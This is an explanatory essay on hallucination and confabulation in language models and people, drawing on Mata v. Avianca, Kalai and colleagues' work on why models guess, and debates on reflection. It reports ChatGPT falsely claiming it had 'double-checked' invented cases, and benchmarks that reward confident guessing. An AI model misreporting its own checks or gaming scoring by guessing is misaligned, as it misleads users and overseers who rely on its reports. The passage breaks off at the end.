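# Grounding, error correction and self-examination as remedies for confident error in people and language models

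## What is a plausible but unreliable answer, and what remedies are proposed?

A confident error is a false answer that shows no doubt and has no visible sign of being false. Both people and language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can make one. When a language model produces a plausible statement that is false or unsupported, it is called a hallucination. Psychologists say people confabulate when they sincerely give a false account of a memory or of their own reasons. Researchers propose three remedies for both people and models: tying claims to outside evidence, correcting them through feedback, and having the person or model that gave the answer examine it again. A lawsuit over an injured knee shows how much these remedies can differ.

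### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state court, and his firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) recounts the chat history. Schwartz first asked for an argument that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the deadline, and ChatGPT returned general discussion with no case law. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases. ChatGPT supplied them, and six of the decisions submitted to the court did not exist.

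A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on March 1, 2023. He had read it for "a flow" and for grammar but had not looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find several of them either and ordered copies. In April it received excerpts, which ChatGPT had also generated. The leading case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly came from the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. That court's clerk confirmed that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. In June Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

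Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. When he asked for its source, it apologized for the confusion and stated that "upon double-checking" the case did exist and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. It is unclear when this happened. Schwartz's first account suggested that the assurance had misled him before he filed, but his second placed the question after the judge had threatened sanctions in May. Castel treated the shifting story as evidence of bad faith. Whenever Schwartz asked, the reply could not verify the case, because ChatGPT had no way of double-checking anything, as Willison (2023) pointed out in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* within days of the affidavit.

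Four words that people often use interchangeably have different meanings here. *Plausibility* is how closely an answer resembles a true one. *Varghese* had named judges, a docket number and a citation in the proper form, but the resemblance was superficial. The docket number and the citation belonged to other cases, and the opinion opens with a wrongful-death claim and then turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight. *Confidence* is how sure the speaker is, or sounds. *Accuracy* is whether an answer is true or, over many answers, what share of them are. *Reliability* is how regularly a source gives true answers to questions of a certain kind. Schwartz confirmed two of ChatGPT's cases in his own research service, but that was very weak evidence about the others.

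In his *Affidavit* (2023), Schwartz swears that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". He mistook a source's confident statement for evidence that the source was reliable. Confirming that every case existed would not have been enough either. Castel noted that the real decisions in the filing, with one exception and part of another, did not support the points for which Schwartz cited them.

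The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database mainly of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He is probably right, but the figures also depend on who checks, and they don't give an error rate per filing. Recent models have also almost stopped citing academic sources that do not exist, according to an analysis reported by *Nature* and summarized in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. However, fake citations were always the easiest legal errors to catch. Hicks (2026), in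 *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes errors ranging from invented cases to arguments that quietly damage the client's position, and a search by case name will not find such arguments.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next. As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that followed in the training text, then adjusts the model's internal weights to make that token more probable in that context.

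The same calculation later writes the answers. The program picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If x is the user's question and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

No term in this product of conditional probabilities represents truth. The model gives a true answer when the true continuation is also probable, as with the name of the first American president. The user's words and everything the model has already written appear to the right of the vertical bar, and the model predicts the next token from them.

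Nagel (2024), in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, uses this to explain the "double-checking" reply. Once the claim that *Varghese* had extended the deadline was in the context window, the text the model takes in at once, a backstory for the case became a more probable continuation than a retraction. Willison guesses that the training text contains a great many exchanges where someone asks "are you sure?" and the other person answers that they have checked. The tendency is only probabilistic. When Willison asked ChatGPT for a summary of *Varghese* in May 2023, it sometimes produced a realistic fake and sometimes replied that it could find no information.

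Earlier text can improve or worsen a model's later answers. Nagel gave GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, a word problem about ordering pizzas for a basketball lunch, to which the answer is 39. The model wrote out its steps and reached 39. When asked to explain, it repeated those steps accurately. Nagel then posed the same problem but required a one-sentence answer, and the model gave 61. Its explanation first reached 41, two more than the correct answer, but it then reported an oversight, added more slices and ended at 64, closer to its earlier answer of 61. These single runs do not show how often this happens, and Nagel's view that the early mistake spoiled the later reasoning is an interpretation. Still, it is what one would expect of a system that predicts each token from all the text before it.

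### The terms

The remedies come with a vocabulary that different authors use in different ways. The meanings below hold from here on.

| Term | Meaning | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding (evidential) | Tying a statement to documents, measurements or test results outside the speaker's own text or memory | Looking up a train in the timetable before naming the time | Answering from a court opinion that a search tool has put into the input |
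| Sensory grounding | A link between words and perception or action | Knowing what "sour" means from biting a lemon | Learning from photographs paired with captions |
| External feedback | Information about an answer's correctness from outside whoever produced it | A neighbour mentions that the restaurant closed last year | An error message comes back when a computer runs the model's code |
| Verification | Judging whether an answer is correct; whatever does the judging is the verifier | Counting the change at the till | A proof checker accepts or rejects the model's proof |
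| Intrinsic self-correction | The same model produces, judges and rewrites an answer with no tools, labels or outside comment | Nearest equivalent: redoing a sum in one's head | A prompt to review the last answer and fix any mistakes, with nothing added |
| Reflection | In people, examining one's own belief; in models, text that re-examines an answer already reached | Wondering why one feels sure the door is locked | The "double-checking" reply to Schwartz |
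| Calibration | The match between stated confidence and actual accuracy | A forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on eight such days in ten | Of the answers a model labels 80% certain, 80% are right |

The term "grounding" causes the most trouble because philosophers first used it for a different problem. In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more unknown characters, and there seems to be no way to get from the symbols to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five notions of grounding that the literature tends to conflate: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They think the central one for language models is referential grounding, which concerns whether a system's internal states are about things in the world, and that neither a body nor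 training on images is necessary or sufficient for it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adopts the same distinction and proposes that if models do achieve reference, it is because of the traces that human reference has left in language.

None of this settles whether a particular sentence is true. "The Eleventh Circuit" in ChatGPT's text may well have referred to the real court in Atlanta, but that court never decided *Varghese*. A person with good eyesight can misremember what they saw. The evidential sense is the relevant one for confident error, so "grounding" without an adjective has that sense here.

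Some related terms also overlap but differ in meaning. Verification does not always involve external feedback, since a model can judge its own answer. Reflection does not always lead to any change. Calibration does not guarantee accuracy. Someone who gets half the answers right and always claims to be 50% sure is perfectly calibrated, but is wrong too often to be much use as an authority.

### Produce, judge, revise

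Any correction, by a person or a machine, involves producing an answer, judging it, and revising it in light of the judgement. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of correction methods, formalises these three stages. A language model M takes an input x and gives a first answer ŷ = M(x). A critic C looks at both and returns feedback, c = C(x, ŷ). A refiner R uses the input, answer and feedback to write a new answer, R(x, ŷ, c). The survey compares the stages to a patient, a doctor's diagnosis and a treatment. The feedback can be a score, which is easy to use in training, or a written comment, which can identify what is wrong. M, C and R may be three different systems or one model under three different prompts.

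Outside information can enter at each stage. At the start, someone can put relevant documents into x so that the first draft draws on them. For the judging stage, Pan and colleagues list other trained models, tools such as code interpreters, knowledge sources such as Wikipedia, and external measures of quality. Outside information can also enter at the revision, where the reviser needs a source because learning that *Varghese* is fake does not supply a real case to replace it. If no outside information enters at any stage, the process is intrinsic self-correction.

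Schwartz and LoDuca had a chance to avoid or correct the error at every stage. At the start, the research service gave Schwartz too little to draft from. LoDuca then reviewed the draft, but for style. Schwartz did look up *Varghese* on his own and, as he told the court, "couldn't find it". This external feedback was correct, but he cited the case anyway or, on the other reading of his testimony, later submitted the excerpt without mentioning the failed search. He explained the evidence away by supposing that the decision was unpublished, on appeal or hard to get at. Language models usually fail earlier, at detecting the error. Ryo Kamoi, who surveyed the research with colleagues, told Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that a model must detect an error before it can fix it, and that detection is the bottleneck.

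Methods also differ in when they correct errors. Correction during training changes the model's weights, and so affects every later answer. Developers may reward outputs that human raters prefer, or train a model on those of its own outputs that a critic has passed. This requires access to the weights and usually feedback in a form that a training algorithm can use, such as a score. Correction during generation leaves the weights alone and steers the answer as the model produces it, for instance by scoring each step of a proof and abandoning weak lines of reasoning early, much as a speaker stops halfway through a sentence and starts again. Correction afterwards works on a finished draft. Anyone can attempt it with any chatbot, since it needs no access to the model's internals. Schwartz attempted it when he asked whether the case was real, but by then the mistake was part of the input.

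### Truth or only confidence?

The question to put to every remedy is whether it adds information about the truth or only adds confidence. For human reflection this is an old dispute, with Ernest Sosa on the side of greater reliability and Hilary Kornblith arguing that people mostly come away surer and no more accurate. Probability theory gives a way to make the question exact. Suppose an answer passes some check. The odds that it is true should then change by a fixed factor:

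odds after the check = odds before × P(pass | answer true) ÷ P(pass | answer false)

Suppose a chatbot confirms 95% of real cases when asked, and 95% of fake ones too. The factor is 1, so its "yes" should not change anyone's estimate of whether a case is real. If a search of court records finds 99% of real cases and wrongly turns up a match for 1% of fake ones, the factor is 99. ChatGPT's true figures in the spring of 2023 are unknown, but it confirmed both *Varghese* and the other invented cases, which suggests a factor close to 1. With the hypothetical figures for the court-records search, finding no match lowers the odds that a case is real, multiplying them by 1% ÷ 99%, or 1/99. Schwartz's own search for *Varghese* found no match, and he did not act on it.

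A check can pass right answers more often than wrong ones even when it uses no outside information. GPT-4 could do all the arithmetic in the pizza problem but got the answer wrong when it had no room to work through it, so a careful second pass might in principle have recovered the right answer from what the model had already learned. People rely on the same possibility when they redo a sum on paper. A remedy without outside input may therefore still work. Experiments have to measure how much more often a given check passes right answers than wrong ones, and whether the revision that follows corrects more answers than it spoils.

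## Why do people and language models make confident errors?

A remedy is more likely to work if it acts on the cause of the error. Researchers now understand two causes fairly well in language models: the limits of what a model can learn from text, and the way developers score its answers. Psychologists have studied confident error in people for much longer and have found causes that look rather different. Researchers still disagree about whether models judge anything or only produce text that resembles judgement.

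### Errors from error-free text

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) accept that models repeat mistakes from their training text, but prove that errors like this one would occur even if every sentence in that text were true.

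The proof has to account for models that never err, because they are easy to build. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that only recites its training documents. But both fail at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to match the probabilities of text in general.

The argument compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Imagine a quiz in which someone flips a fair coin before each item. On heads, the item is a true statement from the same source as the training text. On tails, it is a plausible false statement picked at random. The player has to say which it is. Any language model can play, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| plausible false statements, the rule is to call an item true when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues prove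 that

share of the model's own statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of quiz items it misjudges − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is tiny when there are far more possible errors than valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of calibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and the share of real text those statements make up.

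The model can fail the quiz in two ways, and each leads to false statements when it writes. If a false statement scores above the threshold, the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the 1/(2|E|) probability that it appears in the quiz. If true statements making up 30% of real text score below the threshold, they account for 15% of quiz items, since only half the items are real text. A calibrated model must also produce statements below the threshold about 30% of the time, and nearly all of those will be false because false statements vastly outnumber true ones there.

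Pretraining keeps δ small. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real text, so if the total probability above the threshold were too high or too low, rescaling it would reduce the loss.

Some statements are easy to classify because they follow a pattern, as spelling does, but others follow none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the difference with pet photographs. An algorithm can learn to sort them into cats and dogs, but no algorithm can learn to sort them by the pet's birthday.

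For arbitrary facts like these, the researchers derive a figure for how often a model will err. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. Alan Turing found that such one-offs can be used to estimate what a sample has missed. The next statement from the same source is like those already collected, a fifth of which had no match, so there is roughly a one in five chance that it will concern somebody new. For that person, the model has 365 equally likely dates to choose from, and a guess will be wrong 364 times in 365. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because a model that matches the text will still answer as often as the text does.

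With s for the share of one-offs and N for the number of training statements, the bound for birthdays, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For the example this gives 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%, minus δ. With only a million statements the result would be under 8%, so the rule of thumb that 20% one-offs mean 20% errors needs a very large sample. The number of one-offs matters because it indicates how many facts the text never mentioned; a model could memorise the one-offs themselves.

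Not every invention fits this account. Published works tend to appear many times, in CVs, catalogues and other people's reference lists, yet models were notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is at fault, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. The fake cases in *Mata* probably have the same cause as these references, rather than the cause behind the birthdays. Errors in counting letters also come from the model rather than the data. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. Models receive the word as tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer, spelled the word out and counted one D.

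The bound also applies only to a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. A system that answered questions using a fixed table of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Later training can move a model in that direction and has reduced hallucination a good deal.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. If a model doesn't know someone's birthday, guessing "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score below a fair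 answer containing hallucinations.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published by *Nature*) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. Scoring on accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

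The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The best policy is therefore to answer only when confidence exceeds t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9. Someone who is 80% sure should answer under the 3-point penalty, where the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, but not under the 9-point penalty, where it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. At t = 0 there is no penalty, so guessing is again the best policy. Giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

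Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national exams use them. Telling the model about the penalty is new. If the penalty is hidden, developers will disagree about how cautious a model should be. Stating it allows a single model to do best at every confidence threshold, because the model can guess when the instructions favor guessing and hold back when they don't.

In February 2026 the researchers tested the idea on four models, using a precaution against hallucination. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The table shows the average score without and with the precaution.

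| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | 1-point penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | 1-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

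The precaution lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring, so a developer who wanted a high leaderboard rank would drop it. But it removed far more wrong answers than right ones. The scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Stating the penalty also helped without the precaution, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22.

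The gains in the "no penalty, rule stated" column come from the model choosing the better of its two answers, not from abstaining. The researchers had it choose because abstaining is pointless when there is no penalty.

The experiment shows that a different scoring rule would reward a precaution that ordinary scoring penalizes. The incentive argument makes it plausible that new leaderboards would lead developers to train more honest models, but the experiment doesn't show this. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely attach a confidence threshold to their questions, so a model that avoids guessing when given a threshold may still guess without one.

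### Invented reasons and imagined understanding

Students bluff in exams for much the same reason, but they usually know they are bluffing. People also make confident errors when guessing would gain them nothing and they don't feel that they are guessing.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 passers-by in a store compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

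In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then named products in a supposedly separate task. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across all the word pairs, the share of answers that the pairs were meant to prompt rose from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

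Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe what caused their judgement and instead infer a plausible cause. Outsiders who only hear the situation described tend to give the same reasons. On this account, people report the real cause correctly when it happens to be plausible, and they feel no different when they get it wrong.

The stocking study is stronger evidence that people were unaware of an influence than that the reasons they gave were false. A shopper who works from left to right looking for better fabric, finds no difference and settles on the last pair really has been judging fabric. The effect of position shows up only across many shoppers. The Tide study is harder to explain this way, although the box may well have played some part too.

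People can also be wrong about how much they understand. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. In the first of their twelve studies, sixteen Yale graduate students rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood things such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how some of these worked and rated their understanding again. Trying to explain was enough to lower their ratings, without anyone correcting them. In later studies the drop was much smaller for facts such as capital cities, and there was little or none for procedures such as baking biscuits or for the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion strongest for devices with visible parts. They suggest that people mistake what they could work out with the object in front of them for what they already know.

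Readers and listeners also tend to trust statements that are easier to take in. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the more legible statements true more often, though the colour was unrelated to their accuracy.

Repetition has a similar effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino (1977) had students rate the truth of 60 plausible statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings for the new statements stayed flat. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what the participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated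 skirt worn by Scots. These effects are small, about half a point, but they occur for both true and false statements.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) describes a mock trial in which jurors found the more confident witnesses more credible and more expert. Judging other people by their confidence and fluency is often reasonable, because speakers tend to be more fluent about what they know. But a language model can be as fluent about an invented court case as about a real one, so its fluency doesn't indicate whether the case exists.

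### A difference of kind or of degree?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think that human and machine answers resemble each other only superficially. They divide judgement into seven stages and find what they call a fault line at each.

| Fault line | What people use | What models use, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding (sensory) | Perception, the body and social contact | Text |
| Parsing | A situation with agents, intentions and threats | Strings cut into tokens |
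| Experience | Remembered events, intuitive physics and psychology | Statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | No aims of their own |
| Causality | Causal models and counterfactuals | Correlations |
| Metacognition | Monitoring of uncertainty, and the option of not judging | A forced answer |
| Value | Identity, morals and real stakes | Predictions that cost the model nothing |

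Nothing in next-token prediction marks a continuation as true or false. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that such a system hallucinates by default, and that its answers are true only when probable text happens to match the facts or some outside mechanism constrains the output. They call the result *Epistemia*, the condition in which "linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation", so that users feel they have an answer without having judged it.

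A reply to the paper rejects the claim that models cannot do these things. It argues that any finite reasoner has to act without proof, and so needs a way to turn degrees of confidence into behaviour. People adjust theirs through the consequences they suffer, and models through statistical patterns, but both change their behaviour when confidence crosses a threshold. It concludes that people and models differ in how well they are calibrated, not in kind.

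Metacognition is the easiest fault line to test, because Quattrociocchi and colleagues make definite claims about it. They write that models cannot realise they don't know something, and that "I'm not sure" is only a phrase, with no internal confidence signal behind it. A model must output some text, but that text can be "I don't know", and the figures for GPT-5-mini suggest that this answer carries information. With no scoring rule in the question, the model answered 36.8% of the SimpleQA questions and got 43% of those right. When the researchers told it to guess, it answered 98.5%. Accuracy rose only from 16.0% to 21.8% of all questions, while errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. If its performance on the questions it had already answered stayed about the same, it got only around 9% of the additional ones right, which means it had been abstaining on questions it was likely to get wrong.

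That is hard to reconcile with a complete lack of metacognition, at least if the word refers to what a system can do, but it isn't evidence of good calibration. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for wrong answers, all four models in the *Nature* experiment scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained every time. They answered far too often when they were less than 75% or 90% likely to be right, respectively. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, both people and models are usually more confident when they are right, but both overstate their confidence.

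Psychologists distinguish monitoring, which is assessing one's own knowledge, from control, which is acting on that assessment. *I-CALM* (2026), a method that asks a model for a confidence score and tells it the payoffs for answering and abstaining, draws on this distinction and cites research showing that people become more accurate when they can withhold answers they feel unsure of. Models can fail at control even when their monitoring is adequate. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) studies AI agents that commit to forecasts about things nobody could know. It likens this to the illusion of validity, people's unwarranted confidence in a judgement that fits the evidence in front of them. A single instruction was enough to make the agents act on their own judgement, whereas training people out of a bias rarely works so well. The size of the instruction's effect suggests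 that the fault is not built into the architecture.

The confidence scores that models report are a less reliable guide, because a model can sensibly withhold an answer and still report a score that means something else or nothing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tested fourteen models with instructions to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no substantive answer. The share of abstentions followed by a 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6%, with a median of 35.6%. Some models typically reported values such as 0.95 instead, which may have expressed confidence in the decision to abstain.

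So the reply is more convincing on metacognition, but it doesn't follow that the other six differences also come down to calibration. Acting on a threshold requires little, since even a smoke alarm does it, and a system could be perfectly calibrated while having no goals and nothing to lose.

Sensory grounding is a harder case because it's unclear what errors we should expect from a lack of it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give the example of a transcript containing the threat "say that again and see what happens", which a model might take as neutral because it cannot hear the voice. A person who had only the transcript couldn't hear the voice either, so a fair test would give the person and the model the same evidence. The paper extends its objection even to models that accept images and sound. It counts their access to the world as derivative because they receive encoded inputs and don't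 explore anything.

Sensory contact may contribute to understanding, but it is poor protection against confident error. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had the stockings in front of them. Rozenblit and Keil's students had used zips all their lives, and their illusion of understanding was strongest for objects with visible parts. Sight would not help a model with Kalai's birthday either, because a person's appearance doesn't reveal the date. The model would need evidential grounding, such as a birth certificate. Sensory contact could still matter for questions about bodies, spaces and moods.

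Quattrociocchi also offers experimental support in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. Fifty people and six models rated the credibility of news sources and justified their ratings. The models often reached similar verdicts, but their justifications reflected patterns in language, while people referred to outside facts, past events and experience. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it relies on people's explanations of their own judgements, which Nisbett and Wilson found untrustworthy. The people may have responded to a familiar name or a professional layout and supplied the facts afterwards.

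The idea of Epistemia doesn't depend on all seven fault lines. The article describes it as a flaw in how people interpret models, while the paper describes it as a property of the systems and not a psychological quirk. The article's version fits the evidence better, because experiments on fluency and repetition found that people took ease of processing as a sign of truth long before chatbots existed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are also right that accuracy alone would not fix it. Even if every case in the *Mata* filing had been real, LoDuca would have had no better grounds for signing it unchecked.

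## Can people correct themselves by thinking again?

Rereading the *Mata* filing would not have shown LoDuca that *Varghese* was fake, because he knew nothing that could have exposed it. Many other mistakes are made by people who know enough to catch them. Someone who adds up a bill wrongly usually knows how to add, and may well get it right on another attempt. Philosophers disagree about how much people gain by re-examining their own beliefs. Psychologists have measured the gain for several kinds of error and found that it varies a great deal among them.

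### Sosa against Kornblith

Sosa thinks there are two grades of knowledge. People have animal knowledge when a reliable ability, such as good eyesight, gives them a true belief. They have reflective knowledge when they also have a well-founded view of how reliable the source of that belief is. Sosa compares having animal knowledge alone to "lucking into some benefit in the dark".

In *Reflective Knowledge*, a review of Sosa's 2009 book of the same name, Schmitt explains how reflection could make people more reliable if they use their views about sources to decide which beliefs to keep. Suppose Anna has learned 100 things from a colleague who is right 90% of the time and 100 from another who is right half the time. Of her 200 beliefs, 140 (70%) are true. If she drops what she learned from the less reliable colleague, 90% of her remaining beliefs are true. But she has to know which colleague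 is less reliable. If she drops half her beliefs at random, she stays at about 70%, and if she mixes up the two colleagues, she falls to 50%.

Kornblith doubts that people usually have this kind of knowledge about themselves. Chudnoff (2015), in a review of Kornblith's *On Reflection*, lays out the argument. Beliefs that survive scrutiny are better only if they are more reliable, which requires the scrutiny itself to be reliable. That in turn requires people to be able to tell reliably why they hold their beliefs, and the argument concludes from psychology that they can't. The main evidence is work like Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, in which shoppers gave reasons that had little to do with the position effect. On Kornblith's view, people who reflect mostly endorse what they already believed. In terms of the odds formula, he thinks the factor is close to 1 but feels much larger to people.

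Perrine's *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge* disputes the third step. A driver who knows nothing about engines can still notice that the car sounds odd and take it to a garage. Similarly, people can notice that much of what John told them turned out to be false, or that their two newspapers contradict each other, without any insight into how their own minds work. This reply succeeds against the argument as stated. But the garage and John's track record are outside information, so in those cases reflection helps by sending people to evidence or by using feedback they already have. Only the contradiction between the newspapers is something a person could discover just by comparing beliefs.

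Kornblith is inconsistent about how bad reflection is. He calls it "a mixed bag" in one place and writes in another that it "fails utterly" to find unreflective errors. He also imagines a doctor deliberating carefully over a hard diagnosis, and argues that unconscious influences will "frequently" frustrate her attempt to be more accurate. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise* asks how often "frequently" is. A failure rate of 1% would trouble hardly anyone except someone who thought introspection was infallible. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often reflection fails, and under what conditions it fails more or less often.

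### Six teams and a pizza order

Nagel argues that whether people can correct themselves by thinking again depends on whether there was any sound reasoning to look back on. Her pizza problem, which GPT-4 solved in one run and failed in another, illustrates the difference.

Six teams are coming to lunch, each with 15 players, a coach and a timekeeper, along with three referees and five organisers. Players eat three slices each, everyone else eats two, and a pizza has eight slices. The 90 players need 270 slices and the 20 other people need 40, for a total of 310. That is 38.75 pizzas, so the organisers should order 39. In the successful run, these steps were still in GPT-4's context window when Nagel asked for an explanation.

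In the run that produced 61, GPT-4 had no written steps to draw on. It began its explanation by counting three slices for each of the 102 people on the teams, as if the coaches and timekeepers were players. With 16 slices for the remaining eight people, that came to 322 slices, or 41 pizzas. GPT-4 then wrote that it had made a mistake, and repeated the same sum. Next it wrote that it had counted only one slice per player, although it had counted three, and added two more for each of the 90 players. Those 180 slices added 23 pizzas, which made the total 64, and GPT-4 never explained where 61 came from.

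Nagel sees this as support for Kornblith's claim that reflection is at its worst when people most need it. It fits his idea of ratification less well, since GPT-4 replaced its first answer with another wrong one.

According to Nagel, people can explain the sound reasoning behind an answer in two cases. They may remember the steps they have just taken, or their quick answer may condense a method they learned long ago and can still lay out. If the answer was a random slip, no sound reasoning led to it, and anyone who looks for some will invent support. Nagel concedes that even in the two good cases the thinker may not become more accurate, because the answer was already right. The benefit is mainly for listeners, who can follow the steps and catch mistakes.

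The comparison with people is limited because GPT-4 had the exact text of its earlier steps available, whereas people have to remember theirs, and an invented line of reasoning can feel just like a remembered one. Still, the distinction suggests that people should work a problem out before they commit to an answer. Nagel cites research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock that is consistent with this. It found that people generally judge more accurately if they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves.

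### Catching a slip

People are very good at correcting themselves when they press the wrong key. Rabbitt (1966) had volunteers press one of four or ten keys in response to a stream of signals. When they corrected a wrong press, the correction came 100 to 150 milliseconds faster than an equivalent correct response. In one ten-key task, according to *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, they corrected every error without feedback.

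Vidal, Burle and Hasbroucq (2020), in *Errors and Action Monitoring*, describe a later experiment where corrections took 179 milliseconds on average, compared with 382 for correct responses to a signal. A thumb muscle must start contracting at least 70 milliseconds before the key goes down, so people must have begun the correction about 110 milliseconds after the mistake. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a burst of activity, the error negativity, that starts just before the wrong press and peaks shortly after it. *Internal and external information in error processing* reports this burst when people pressed the wrong key, but no clear difference between right and wrong presses when the feedback arrived, presumably because people already knew whether they had made a mistake.

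Yeung and Summerfield (2012), in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, explain such corrections with a model of how people decide. The brain keeps a running total x of the evidence for one response over the other:

x at the next moment = x now + δ + random noise

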